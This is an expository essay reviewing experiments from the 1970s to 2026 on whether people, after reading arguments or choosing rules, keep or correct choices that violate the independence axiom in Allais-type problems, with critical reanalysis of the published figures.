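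Subjects who kept Gambles 1 and 4 in Slovic and Tversky's version of the Allais problem did not necessarily reject Savage's axiom, the sure-thing principle. The problem was stated in probabilities alone, so a subject could instead deny the extra premise that it makes no difference which tickets win. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum, however, cites their paper as an example of work that treats the Allais and Ellsberg problems as evidence against the axiom.

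Slovic and Tversky's second experiment reversed the order. A different group of 39 subjects read the same reasons about the same problems, and rated the reasons on a numerical scale before making any choices. According to Mongin, their ratings tended to favour Allais's reasons, but their choices clearly agreed with expected utility.

The same arguments may have had such different results because people like to stick to what they have already done. Subjects in the first experiment had committed themselves to an answer before they read anything, and reading only the opposing side may have put them on the defensive. Subjects in the second had no earlier answer to defend. If commitment explains the difference, some of the persistence in the first experiment was inertia rather than a judgement about the axiom. But commitment should also have kept the expected utility choosers from switching, so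 it would mostly have preserved the group's original split.

In the second experiment, people preferred one side's reasons and then acted on the other's, and commitment does not explain this. The ratings may have measured something other than conviction. "A sure fortune is worth having" is easy to understand and hard to disagree with, so someone may rate it highly without thinking it settles the matter. The argument for independence is more abstract, and people may rate it lower but still find, when they choose, that it has changed how they see the gambles. Group tendencies can also mislead, because a few subjects who felt strongly about certainty could raise the overall rating for Allais's side even if most people slightly preferred Savage's.

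Mongin writes that Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion from the paper because they could not reconcile its two experiments. Their caution seems right. The first experiment still counts as evidence, but the second makes it much less clear that the 17 Allais choosers were expressing settled reflective preferences, meaning what a person would prefer after adequate information, argument and thought. If the order of reading and choosing matters this much, people may need more than one round of each to work out what they think.

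### MacCrimmon and Larsson's rules

In the last paper in the series, from 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson had 19 subjects work through a large set of choice problems and then rate general rules of conduct. They did not try to persuade the subjects, and they held no interview or second round of choices.

MacCrimmon and Larsson gave subjects numerical variations on common consequence problems, such as the original Allais problem, and on common ratio problems. Because they asked many questions of each type, they could distinguish people who regularly violated the axiom from people who answered erratically. In a single pair of choices, a slip of attention looks the same as a firm preference.

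The rules were also more varied than the earlier prepared answers, which had defended choices in particular problems. Most of the rules were instructions. According to Mongin, some restated axioms, including several versions of independence, and others were rules of thumb that contradict the axioms, such as preferring certainty in some circumstances. Others stated weaker conditions that follow from the axioms, or concerned the use of utilities. Subjects rated each rule from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement).

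For both types of problem, subjects gave lower average marks to the rules in the spirit of expected utility than to the rule of preferring certainty. Yet the averages were rather high, above 5, for conflicting rules. Mongin suspects that subjects were biased towards accepting rules. They may have agreed with a sensible-sounding rule before considering what it rules out, which would inflate support for both the axioms and their rivals.

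MacCrimmon and Larsson then compared the marks with the choices. On the common ratio problems, they divided their subjects into three groups:

| Choices on the common ratio problems | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Entirely consistent with the expected utility rules | 3 |
| Partly consistent | 4 |
| Clearly inconsistent | 12 |

The three consistent subjects rated the expected utility rules very slightly higher than the rule favouring certainty, while the twelve inconsistent subjects rated the rule favouring certainty notably higher. On these problems, people tended to approve of the rules they had followed, which is some evidence that the violations reflected the subjects' views and were not just mistakes.

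The common consequence problems do not fit this account. Ten of the 19 subjects made all their choices in line with expected utility, yet on average these ten also preferred the rule favouring certainty to the one they had followed.

Some subjects were also inconsistent between the two sets of problems, both of which test independence. Only three people were entirely consistent on the common ratio problems, so at most three of the 19 were entirely consistent on both sets. Twelve people clearly violated the rules on one set and ten fully satisfied them on the other, so at least three must have done both. Either these subjects had no single attitude to the axiom that guided them from one problem to the next, or they had one and their choices did not follow it.

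Group averages do not show how many people accepted a rule they had broken. Suppose that the twelve people who clearly violated independence gave it an average mark of 6. All twelve might have given it a 6, mildly approving of a rule they had broken, or six might have given it a 10 and six a 2, in which case half contradicted themselves and half consistently opposed the axiom. Mongin criticises MacCrimmon and Larsson for publishing only averages, because individual marks would have settled the matter and would not have been hard to provide for 19 subjects. He knows of one later attempt at such a count, a 2017 doctoral thesis by V. Eli. Eli identified a group of subjects as rational and found that more of them endorsed a rule favouring certainty than a rule based on expected utility. Mongin thinks this result needs checking with a wider set of rules.

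MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that "many careful, intelligent decision makers" seem to violate some of the axioms, "even upon reflection on their choices". Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because subjects reflected on rules after choosing but had no chance to revise a choice that conflicted with a rule they approved of. Some might have corrected it at once, as Savage did.

### Why the results point in different directions

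| Study | Steps | Who presented or discussed the reasons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCrimmon | Choices, reasons, interview | Prepared answers, then the experimenter in person | Shift towards expected utility |
| Moskowitz | Choices, reasons, choices | Prepared answers and other subjects | Shift towards expected utility, but many kept Allais choices |
| Slovic and Tversky, first experiment | Choices, reasons, choices | A written argument against the subject's own choices | 17 of 29 chose Allais's way at the end |
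| Slovic and Tversky, second experiment | Reasons, choices | Written reasons, which subjects rated | Ratings favoured Allais, choices favoured expected utility |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson | Choices, rules | Written rules, which subjects rated | Higher average marks for certainty than for expected utility rules |

MacCrimmon's result differs from that of Slovic and Tversky's first experiment partly because the two papers measured different things. MacCrimmon mainly reported a change in people's choices, while Slovic and Tversky's figure of 17 out of 29 is the number who violated the axiom at the end. A group can move towards the axiom even if most of its members still violate it. If 22 of 29 people began with Allais choices and five gave them up, a researcher could report either a shift towards expected utility or a final count of 17 Allais choosers. Moskowitz's results were mixed in this way.

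A real disagreement probably remains, and the interview is the obvious explanation. MacCrimmon's interviewer could correct a misunderstanding, but he could also steer the subject. Slovic and Tversky removed the steering, but also the check on understanding. A subject who skimmed or misunderstood their argument would choose Gambles 1 and 4 again, just like someone who had understood the argument and rejected it. So MacCrimmon's design probably overstates how many people accept the axiom on reflection, and Slovic and Tversky's probably overstates how many reject it.

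The wording of the problems would have had an effect in the same direction. MacCrimmon's version assigned the prizes to states of the world, which makes the shared result easy to see. Slovic and Tversky stated only probabilities, so their subjects had to find the parallel with the help of the written argument. Mongin suggests that this change alone could have made final choices more favourable to Allais. Because Slovic and Tversky both changed the wording and removed the interview, comparing the two papers cannot separate the effects. Separating them would take four groups, one for each combination of wording and interview, with subjects drawn from the same population.

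Mongin nevertheless thinks that Slovic and Tversky's first experiment and MacCrimmon and Larsson's ratings support each other, because in one people chose against expected utility after reading an argument, and in the other they approved of a rule that conflicts with it. A few clear cases would be enough to show that some thoughtful people reject the axiom. But neither paper follows a person through every step. Slovic and Tversky's subjects chose a second time without saying which general rule they accepted, and MacCrimmon and Larsson's subjects judged the rules without choosing again. Mongin proposes combining the two designs.

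*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977), a review of research from 1971 to 1975, described challenges to the acceptability of the utility axioms as one way in which psychology was entering the study of how people should decide. But Tversky's 1979 paper with Daniel Kahneman treated the Allais problem as evidence about how people behave. Mongin credits the historian Wade Hands with observing that the two psychologists left questions about how people ought to choose to the defenders of expected utility. Mongin regrets that they did, because the conflict between the two 1974 experiments called for more experiments of the same kind.

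## The Slovic and Tversky experiment repeated with real payments

The experiments of the 1970s left open whether Slovic and Tversky's main result would hold for more than 29 people, or for people with money at stake. In 2024, the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 subjects and real payments (*Theory and Decision*). *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) lists theirs as one of a handful of experiments that followed a 2010 proposal by the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa. He suggested that researchers stop assuming that people who violate an axiom have made a mistake, and instead show them the axiom and what their choices imply. In his view, people who then revise their choices considered the original ones irrational, so teaching might lead them to follow the theory, while people who persist consider their violations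 rational.

Humphrey and Kruse's second reason for using this design was that a choice made just after reading an argument about an axiom is more informative about a person's opinion of it than an ordinary choice. Milton Friedman and Savage argued in 1952 that the axioms' intuitive appeal was indirect evidence that expected utility describes behaviour, since nobody would deliberately break a rule they found compelling. The economist Chris Starmer objected in 2005 that this assumes people's judgements about an axiom govern what they choose, and that Friedman and Savage had no evidence for that assumption. By the same reasoning, a researcher cannot infer someone's opinion of an axiom from an ordinary choice.

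### The design

The subjects were volunteers from the database of an economics laboratory at the University of Osnabrück. Because of the pandemic lockdown, they took part in online meetings, where they could see the experimenter but not one another. Each made 30 choices between pairs of lotteries in random order, two of which formed an Allais problem.

Every lottery assigned prizes to tickets numbered 1 to 100, which the screen showed as a strip. In each part of the Allais problem, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same amount whichever lottery the subject chose, so under the sure-thing principle only the first 25 tickets should matter. Slovic and Tversky's version stated only probabilities, whereas the strip showed which tickets won each prize, so doubts about which tickets won cannot explain a violation. The strip may also have made the principle easier to follow from the start.

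After the 30 choices, the experiment continued as follows:

1. Subjects saw the two parts of the Allais problem again, along with their own answers.
2. As in Slovic and Tversky's experiment, they read one argument against those answers: Savage's if they had violated the sure-thing principle in either direction, Allais's if they had followed it.
3. They made both choices again.

The instructions presented the argument as the way some economists would interpret the subject's behaviour. They also stated that no answer was right or wrong and that subjects did not have to do as the economists suggested.

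At the end, the computer picked one of each subject's 32 choices at random, and the subject received the outcome of the lottery they had chosen. The average payment was €13.05, including a €5 fee for taking part. The stakes were therefore modest, and each of the two repeated choices had only a 1 in 32 chance of determining the payment.

Paying people this way has a drawback in an experiment about independence. Someone who thinks of the whole session as a single compound lottery sees each choice as giving a 1/32 chance of playing the gamble they choose and a 31/32 chance of something else. This makes no difference if their preferences satisfy independence, but the experiment is testing whether they do. For people who violate independence, the method reveals their preferences only if they consider each choice by itself, as economists who use it usually assume.

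The other 28 choices were a check on the online format. Humphrey and Kruse took them from six well-known studies, none run online, that had found violations of expected utility. The choices allowed 12 separate tests, and nine showed significant violations like those in the original studies. The nine included all six tests in which Humphrey and Kruse had raised the prizes to allow for inflation.

### How people's choices changed

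At first, 87 subjects followed the sure-thing principle and 60 violated it. After the arguments, 86 followed it and 61 violated it. The share of violators was about 41% both times, and the change in overall compliance was not statistically significant (p = 0.90). But 65 subjects switched, with 32 of the 60 initial violators moving to compliance and 33 of the 87 initial compliers moving away from it.

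Humphrey and Kruse report the movements in three comparisons, which can be combined into one table. In the table, x is the number of people who switched from the Allais pattern to the reverse pattern. Based on the three comparisons, x could be anywhere from 0 to 9.

| First choices | Argument read | Followed the principle afterwards | Allais pattern afterwards | Reverse pattern afterwards | Total |
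|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle | Allais's | 54 | 31 | 2 | 87 |
| Allais pattern | Savage's | 16 | 17 | x | 33 + x |
| Reverse pattern | Savage's | 16 | 2 | 9 − x | 27 − x |
| Total | | 86 | 50 | 11 | 147 |

Humphrey and Kruse describe the two kinds of violation as similarly common at the start. If this means that a conventional test would find no significant difference, then between 33 and 38 people began with the Allais pattern and between 22 and 27 with the reverse. After the arguments, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and 11 the reverse, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. The arguments left the number of violations almost unchanged but increased the share that followed the pattern Allais defended.

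Two shifts account for this. Savage's argument led most people with the reverse violation to abandon it, with 16 switching to following the principle and two to the Allais pattern. Meanwhile, 31 people who had followed the principle adopted the Allais pattern after reading the case for it, and only 16 moved the other way.

The Allais pattern gained 31 people and lost 16, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive, but that does not follow, because many more people read it. Allais's argument persuaded 31 of its 87 readers, or 36%. Savage's argument had at most 38 readers with the Allais pattern and persuaded 16 of them, or between 42% and 48%. It persuaded 53% of all 60 of its readers. Each reader of Savage's argument was therefore, if anything, more likely to be persuaded.

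The table also separates two groups that Slovic and Tversky's total of 17 out of 29 combined. Of the 50 people who ended with the Allais pattern, 31 had read only the argument in its favour. Only 17 had started with the pattern, read Savage's case against it and kept it. These 17 people, about 12% of all subjects, are the best candidates for the considered violations Allais had in mind. Another 54 people, or 37%, followed the principle throughout, even after reading Allais's case against it.

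Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right and that violating the sure-thing principle can be reasonable. Their data show that some people keep the Allais pattern even with money at stake and after reading an argument against it. The data don't show whether these people are being reasonable, and some may have misunderstood Savage's argument, as in the original experiment. Some of the switching would probably have occurred without any argument, because people often answer the same question differently the second time. The experiment can't show how much, because no group repeated the choices without reading an argument.

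### The missing argument for the reverse pattern

Nobody in the experiment read an argument for the reverse pattern. People who followed the principle read an argument only for the Allais pattern, and people with the reverse pattern read an argument only for following the principle. This design favours the result that Humphrey and Kruse found.

By a rough calculation, two equally persuasive arguments would produce nearly the same imbalance as the experiment did. Suppose that 35 people begin with the Allais pattern, 25 with the reverse pattern and 87 with neither, and that each argument persuades 40% of its readers. About 35 of the 87 then adopt the Allais pattern and 21 of the original 35 keep it, for a total of 56, while only 15 of the 25 keep the reverse pattern.

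Humphrey and Kruse anticipate the objection. They say they know of no argument for the reverse pattern, and they concede that an excess of Allais choices is unsurprising if both arguments in the experiment have some force. But they wanted to find out whether either argument would persuade anyone, and did not assume that it would. This answer is fair but limited. If Allais's argument had persuaded nobody, the final count would have been about 19 to 11. The imbalance is evidence that a substantial minority finds Allais's reasoning attractive on first reading, but not that people in general prefer it to Savage's.

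The lack of an argument for the reverse pattern also makes its collapse harder to interpret. Humphrey and Kruse suggest that people treat a violation as a mistake when they can see no justification for it, and correct it once someone points it out. On this view, the Allais pattern survives better because people can see a justification for it. But people may also have chosen the reverse pattern carelessly, and so had little reason to defend it. Researchers could learn more by giving some of the compliers a plausible-sounding argument for the reverse pattern. If a third of them adopted that pattern too, the success of Allais's argument would be weak evidence of its merits.

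So reflection can create a systematic violation as well as remove one. Humphrey and Kruse compare this with a 2009 market experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, in which trading experience removed some violations and introduced others. Some economists had expected such experience to teach people to choose consistently.

Nudges steer people's choices without forbidding any option, and their defenders often say that nudges help people avoid what those people would themselves call mistakes. Humphrey and Kruse write that nobody can defend a nudge towards the sure-thing principle in this way if violations survive argument. That is too sweeping, because 32 of the 60 violators did change their choices to follow the principle. The defence might work for them, but whoever designs the nudge cannot tell beforehand who they are.

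### Were subjects only doing what the experimenter wanted?

Each subject read one argument, which the experimenter attributed to economists, and could then act on it. Some may have switched to avoid seeming stubborn. Humphrey and Kruse hope the payments discouraged this, but they do not rely on that and offer two other replies.

If subjects simply obeyed whichever argument they read, both groups should have switched equally often. But 53% of those who read Savage's argument switched to complying with the axiom, while 36% of those who read Allais's switched to his pattern, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Obedience therefore cannot explain all the switching if it was equally common in both groups, though it may explain some. The groups also differed from the start, because subjects' first choices determined which argument they read. Those who first violated the axiom, and so read Savage's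 argument, may have been less sure of their answers and more willing to change them for any reason.

The second reply comes from Kruse's 2022 doctoral thesis at Osnabrück. In one treatment, subjects read only the argument against their own choices, as in the 2024 experiment. In the second, everyone read both arguments. Subjects were about as likely to switch in both treatments. Someone who reads both arguments gets no clear signal of what the experimenter wants, so if obedience had driven the switching, subjects should have switched less often in the second treatment.

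This is the better of the two replies, but it raises a puzzle. If people switch because an argument convinces them, also reading the case for their original choice should hold some of them back. Perhaps they had already thought of that case when they first chose. Or being asked to choose again may suggest to people that they should change something, whatever they have read. Kruse's comparison could not detect such an effect, because subjects in both treatments chose twice.

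### The follow-up experiments

The 2024 experiment used only one set of prizes and probabilities, and the Allais pattern is known to appear with some sets but not others. Humphrey and Kruse therefore announced a second experiment that would apply the same method to the common-ratio problem. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, describe this problem and the original Allais problem as the two best-known sources of violations of expected utility. The common-ratio problem would be a useful test because Savage's argument relies on setting aside a column of shared prizes, and this problem has no such column.

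Humphrey and Kruse published a follow-up paper in 2025 that, according to its title, gives more evidence on the "Allais paradoxes". Herweg and colleagues summarise it together with the 2024 paper. They report that participants often kept the choices that violated an axiom, which Humphrey and Kruse took to mean that people found those choices reasonable in context. Herweg and colleagues give no separate figures for the 2025 paper, so their summary adds little to the numbers above.

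The 2025 paper also criticises a rival experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), which found that many people revise their choices to fit axioms they want to follow. According to Herweg and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse object that the experiment offered a revision only to people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it. It therefore did not count people who rejected the axiom from the outset, whose violations are the most likely to be deliberate.

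Humphrey and Meickmann also applied the method to choices over time in a 2022 working paper. They tested the stationarity principle, which holds that delaying two payments by the same amount should not change which one a person prefers. Someone who takes €100 today over €110 next month, but prefers €110 in thirteen months to €100 in twelve, violates it. This closely resembles the Allais problem, with immediate payment in place of certainty. Humphrey and Kruse report that the results were similar to those of their own experiment, which suggests that the mixed response to argument is not limited to gambles.

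## Experiments in which people choose axioms first and then revise

Humphrey and Kruse's subjects read an argument that someone else had written about choices they had already made. An axiom-first experiment instead asks people which axioms they want their choices to follow, and later shows them choices of theirs that conflict with those axioms. Because the subject picked the axioms and made the choices, the experimenter does not have to argue for either. Nielsen and Rehbeck, whose experiment became the model for others of this kind, call a violation a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding what the axiom and their own choices imply, and they let the person judge this.

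### The three stages

Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first stage, subjects considered 18 rules, each shown in a diagram with coloured circles that stood for lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30. Subjects did not know which lottery each circle stood for. For each rule, they decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to make the choice themselves.

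These decisions could affect subjects' pay. Suppose the dice at the end of the session picked a subject's decision about transitivity, and the subject then chose lottery A over B and B over C. A subject who had selected the rule automatically got A rather than C, while a subject who had declined it chose between A and C. Anyone who wanted to make exceptions to transitivity therefore had a reason to decline the rule.

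Six of the 18 rules were axioms. Three of these were independence, transitivity and first-order stochastic dominance. The others were:

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Someone who chooses lottery p from p, q and r also chooses p when only p and q are available. Despite its name, this axiom has nothing to do with mixing gambles.
- *Branch independence.* If two lotteries contain the same component with the same probability, replacing it in both with another component does not change which lottery the person prefers. The Allais problem makes such a replacement when an 89% chance of $500,000 becomes an 89% chance of nothing.
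- *Consistency.* Someone who chooses one lottery over another makes the same choice when it comes up again.

In the second stage, subjects made 33 lottery choices, many of them adapted from earlier studies that had found violations. One question about irrelevant alternatives offered a choice between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10, once on their own and once with a 20% chance of $7 added. Nobody has a reason to choose the chance of $7, but its presence can make the chance of $10 look better. A subject violates the axiom by choosing the chance of $6 when there are two lotteries and the chance of $10 when there are three.

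In the third stage, subjects saw every conflict between a rule they had selected and their lottery choices. Each conflict appeared on its own screen, with a written explanation of the choice the rule implied. Subjects could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. They saw an average of six conflicts and a maximum of 22. If they revised a choice, either the original or the revised version could determine the payment.

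### The control axioms

People might select a rule, whatever its merits, because they want to please the experimenter, want to avoid the effort of choosing or don't understand the diagram. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each axiom with a control axiom of the same form but with the opposite conclusion. Under the control for transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Under the control for independence, someone who prefers p to q must prefer the mixture containing q to the same mixture containing p. The remaining six rules were meaningless distractors, which made it harder to notice that the others came in opposite pairs.

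Subjects could decline both an axiom and its control. Someone who wants to violate independence in only a few problems, as Allais did, should decline both, because the control requires a violation every time.

Subjects selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10% of the time. For independence and its control, the figures were 83% and 14%, so most people were not accepting every rule they saw. But selecting an axiom did not make them more likely to follow it. Subjects violated the axioms they had selected in 30% of cases and those they had declined in 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

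### What subjects did with 468 conflicts

In 468 cases, subjects violated an axiom they had selected. Adding up the question-by-question outcomes in Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix gives 218 cases in which subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom and 59 in which they dropped the axiom. Of the other 191 conflicts, subjects left 175 as they were. In the remaining 16, they changed their choices but either still broke the axiom or dropped it as well.

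The paper's headline figure is that 79% of revisions favoured the axiom. This is 218 of the 277 conflicts that subjects resolved in one of the two simple ways, and it leaves out the other 191 conflicts. Of all 468 conflicts, subjects corrected 47%. Both figures are accurate, but "79% corrected" greatly overstates subjects' agreement with the axioms.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Neither |
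|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 41% |
| Six control axioms, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 44% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| Control for independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 48% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Control for independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 47% |

(Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

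The comparison with the control axioms supports Nielsen and Rehbeck when all six axioms are pooled. Subjects changed their choices to fit an axiom more than twice as often as they did to fit a control, even counting the conflicts they left unresolved. People who select a control axiom may be less attentive than others, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran the comparison on just the subjects who had selected both an axiom and its control. They changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the axiom and 19% of conflicts with the control.

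Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that so many conflicts remained because subjects grew tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts untouched at the first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40% at the last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, subjects had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, so they selected more rules and met more conflicts. In that version, the share left untouched rose from 33% to 65%, an increase that chance would very rarely produce. They also cite a philosophical explanation from Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler: a person can approve of a rule and of a choice that conflicts with it without having to abandon either in general.

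The results for dominance are a warning against treating the unresolved conflicts as considered violations. One question offered these two lotteries:

- A 10% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $16 and an 85% chance of $19.
- A 5% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $3 and a 90% chance of $19.

The second lottery dominates the first, but this is hard to see when comparing them line by line, because $16 looks much better than $3. Subjects selected dominance more often than any other axiom (90% did), yet they changed their choices in only 56 of 194 conflicts (29%). Hardly anyone defends choosing the dominated lottery. Since people often keep that choice even after the experimenter explains the conflict, keeping a choice that violates independence is weak evidence that they think the choice is right.

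### Independence in the laboratory and online

Laboratory subjects corrected violations of independence less often than violations of most other axioms. Of 96 conflicts between independence and their choices, they changed their choices in 33, dropped the axiom in 15 and did neither in 48. They changed their choices to fit independence in 69% of the conflicts where they did one or the other, but in only 34% of all conflicts.

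One of the three independence questions was a small common-ratio problem, which tests for the best-known type of violation the experiment covered. Subjects chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. In the appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck count 37 people who selected independence and violated it on this question. Eleven of them, fewer than a third, changed their choices to fit the axiom. Four dropped the axiom, 21 left the conflict alone, and one made a change that fit neither description.

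The way the experiment presented mixtures may have contributed to subjects leaving conflicts between their choices and the rules they had accepted. The instructions described a mixture as a spinner wheel that awards one lottery or another, but the lottery questions listed only the final probabilities. A subject who rejects the reduction of compound lotteries could accept independence for spinner wheels, violate it in the lottery questions and have no reason to change a choice or drop the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck observe that subjects left conflicts unresolved most often for dominance, independence and branch independence, the three axioms whose diagrams used mixtures. They could not tell whether this reflected people's preferences or the difficulty of the rules.

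They then ran a shorter experiment on independence alone, with 500 college-educated Americans recruited through the online platform Prolific. For each conflict, they asked subjects directly whether they still wanted the rule, and whether they wanted their original choices or the ones the rule would make. In the laboratory, subjects could leave a conflict unresolved by doing nothing, but online they had to say that they wanted to keep both the rule and their choices. Subjects still did so in 40% of cases, so passivity cannot explain all the unresolved conflicts.

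In the online experiment, 75% of subjects selected independence and 25% selected its control, which is the opposite rule. But when subjects saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with the control. A pair of choices that conflicts with the control satisfies independence, so subjects who revised to fit the control replaced choices that satisfied the axiom with choices that violated it.

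This weakens the case that the choices people corrected online were mistakes in Savage's sense. If 31% of people will change their choices to fit an unappealing rule they happened to select, the same willingness could explain why people changed their choices to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that online subjects choose less carefully, which makes any two patterns look more alike, and that the results for independence and its control were already similar in the laboratory. They also found that people who scored worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to select the control. The two groups being compared therefore differ somewhat, and people who understood independence may have had better reasons for their revisions, though the data do not show that they did.

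### The reanalysis and a new sample

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, checked how much these results depend on pooling the axioms. They had reason to check because 55 of 86 later papers citing the experiment used it to support or motivate the view that violations are mistakes, usually without distinguishing between axioms.

Bayle and colleagues first ran Nielsen and Rehbeck's code on the original data and reproduced the published results. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated each conflict as a separate piece of evidence, although one person could supply many, and had given more weight to axioms with more questions. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated, for each person and each axiom, the share of conflicts that the person resolved by changing lottery choices. This measure also counts the conflicts left unresolved.

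Subjects as a group still revised more towards the axioms than towards the controls. When Bayle and colleagues tested each axiom separately, though, the difference was statistically significant only for independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. It was not significant for independence, either in the laboratory or online. The original laboratory counts show how uneven the evidence is:

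| Axiom | Choices changed to fit the axiom | Choices changed to fit its control |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 49 of 63 | 6 of 42 |
| Transitivity | 27 of 41 | 0 of 22 |
| Dominance | 56 of 194 | 7 of 16 |
| Independence | 33 of 96 | 7 of 29 |
| Branch independence | 12 of 22 | 2 of 8 |
| Consistency | 41 of 52 | 3 of 7 |

Some of the nonsignificant differences rest on very few cases. Subjects corrected 79% of their consistency violations, the highest rate for any axiom, but so few selected its control that the test had almost nothing to compare, as Bayle and colleagues acknowledge. Branch independence also passes the test with the original statistical method. Their statement that there is no evidence of perceived mistakes for four of the axioms is therefore too strong for consistency, and the question is open for branch independence.

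The result for transitivity is also less secure than it looks. Of the 41 conflicts with transitivity, 32 came from a single list in which subjects compared one lottery with six rising sums of money. A violation there means something like taking $14.50 over the lottery but then choosing the lottery over $15, which people would naturally correct. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not ask subjects to reconcile this list with the control for transitivity, because they could not explain how to make the list fully intransitive. Most of the corrections towards transitivity therefore have no counterpart for the control.

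The laboratory counts for independence are also small, but the online experiment had 471 conflicts on one side and 216 on the other. That gave it a good chance of detecting a large difference, and it did not detect one.

In March 2025, Bayle and colleagues collected a new sample of 451 Americans on Prolific. They registered their plan in advance and tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. In this sample, 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its control. People who had selected and violated the axiom removed 21% of their violations on average by changing their choices, compared with 7% for the control. A difference this large would very rarely occur by chance, and Bayle and colleagues conclude that the original finding holds for this axiom.

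The online result went in the same direction as the original laboratory result but was smaller. On average, 78% of the online sample selected a rule and 51% selected its opposite, compared with 71% and 17% in the laboratory. At least 29% of the online sample must therefore have selected both, which suggests that many people did not follow the diagrams. Most violations online also remained after the explanation, even for an axiom that people do seem to endorse.

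Bayle and colleagues infer that violations of independence are better understood as "a normative rejection of the axiom". They think this fits the results of Slovic and Tversky and of Humphrey and Kruse, though they also discuss whether people may fail to recognise violations of complex axioms. Their evidence does not establish rejection, since subjects who met a conflict dropped independence in only 16% of cases in the laboratory and 24% online. The reanalysis removes a reason to think that people regard these violations as mistakes, without giving any reason to think that they reject the axiom.

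### An experiment that lets everyone revise

Herweg and colleagues ran their experiment in Bonn in November 2022. They kept the three stages but left out the control axioms. They displayed lotteries so that subjects could see what each would pay on the same draw, which made it possible to anticipate regret. They also let subjects revise every decision, whether or not it conflicted with an axiom they had selected.

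They tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, and avoided axioms that involve mixtures of lotteries. Their results therefore do not directly measure attitudes to the independence axiom. Branch independence is the closest to it of the axioms they tested, and one of their problems is in effect a small Allais problem. The first choice was between €15 for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of €24, a 50% chance of €15 and a 20% chance of nothing. The second was between a 50% chance of €15 and a 30% chance of €24. Choosing the certain €15 in the first and the chance of €24 in the second is the Allais pattern.

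The display gave subjects a reason for this pattern. A random number from 1 to 100 determined the prizes, and the riskier option paid €24 on numbers 21 to 50 in both choices. On those numbers, the safer option paid €15 in the first choice but nothing in the second, so a subject who had taken it might regret the second outcome much more. This difference arises only because the safer option in the second choice, a 50% chance of €15, paid on numbers 51 to 100. In Savage's parallel arrangement, it would pay on 1 to 50. A subject who keeps the Allais pattern here could therefore still accept the sure-thing principle.

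Herweg and colleagues classified each person's behaviour towards each axiom by what happened in the last two stages. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up selecting the axiom and making choices that fitted it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the axiom and still violating it. Their main analysis covers 948 cases (237 subjects and four axioms). In 59% of cases there was no violation at any point, and another 16% were too mixed to classify. The remaining quarter were violations that could be classified, of which about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

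The share of violations that were intentional varied from 45% for dominance to 91% for branch independence. Subjects were also classified individually if their violations were all of one kind, which was true of roughly half of them. Of those classified, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% made only mistakes, and 52% intentionally violated at least one axiom. The last group is only about 23% of all the subjects.

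The visible regret motives do not explain the high intentional share. Another 112 subjects saw the same gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which lists each lottery's prizes and probabilities without showing which prizes coincide. The intentional share was 87% for branch independence and 83% for transitivity, close to or above the figures in the main experiment. Regret over particular draws may still explain why some people violated an axiom in the main experiment, but people mostly stood by their violations in the plainer format too.

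### Which design choices favour one answer?

Herweg and colleagues report that Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball objected in 2021 that a standard axiom looks better beside a nonsensical control, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck gave subjects no hint of why anyone might reject it. When Herweg and colleagues removed the controls, selection rates fell from 82% to 40% for branch independence and from 85% to 54% for consistency. But they also redrew those rules, and their consistency axiom is stronger because it requires people to treat two lotteries with the same probabilities alike even when the prizes fall on different numbers. Transitivity is the only rule that both experiments drew in the same way, and its rate fell from 83% to 68%. That drop is a better guide to the effect of the controls, though the subjects, the language and the wording also differed.

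Nielsen and Rehbeck defend the controls as a check on obedience, since both kinds of rule came from the same experimenter in the same format. The controls can detect people who select every rule, but not people who guess that an economist wants them to select the sensible ones. They say that neutral controls would be better where researchers can construct them, and that rules with real trade-offs would help to show how strongly people support the axioms. A rule that favours certainty, like the one MacCrimmon and Larsson's subjects rated, would be an obvious candidate to compare with the independence axiom.

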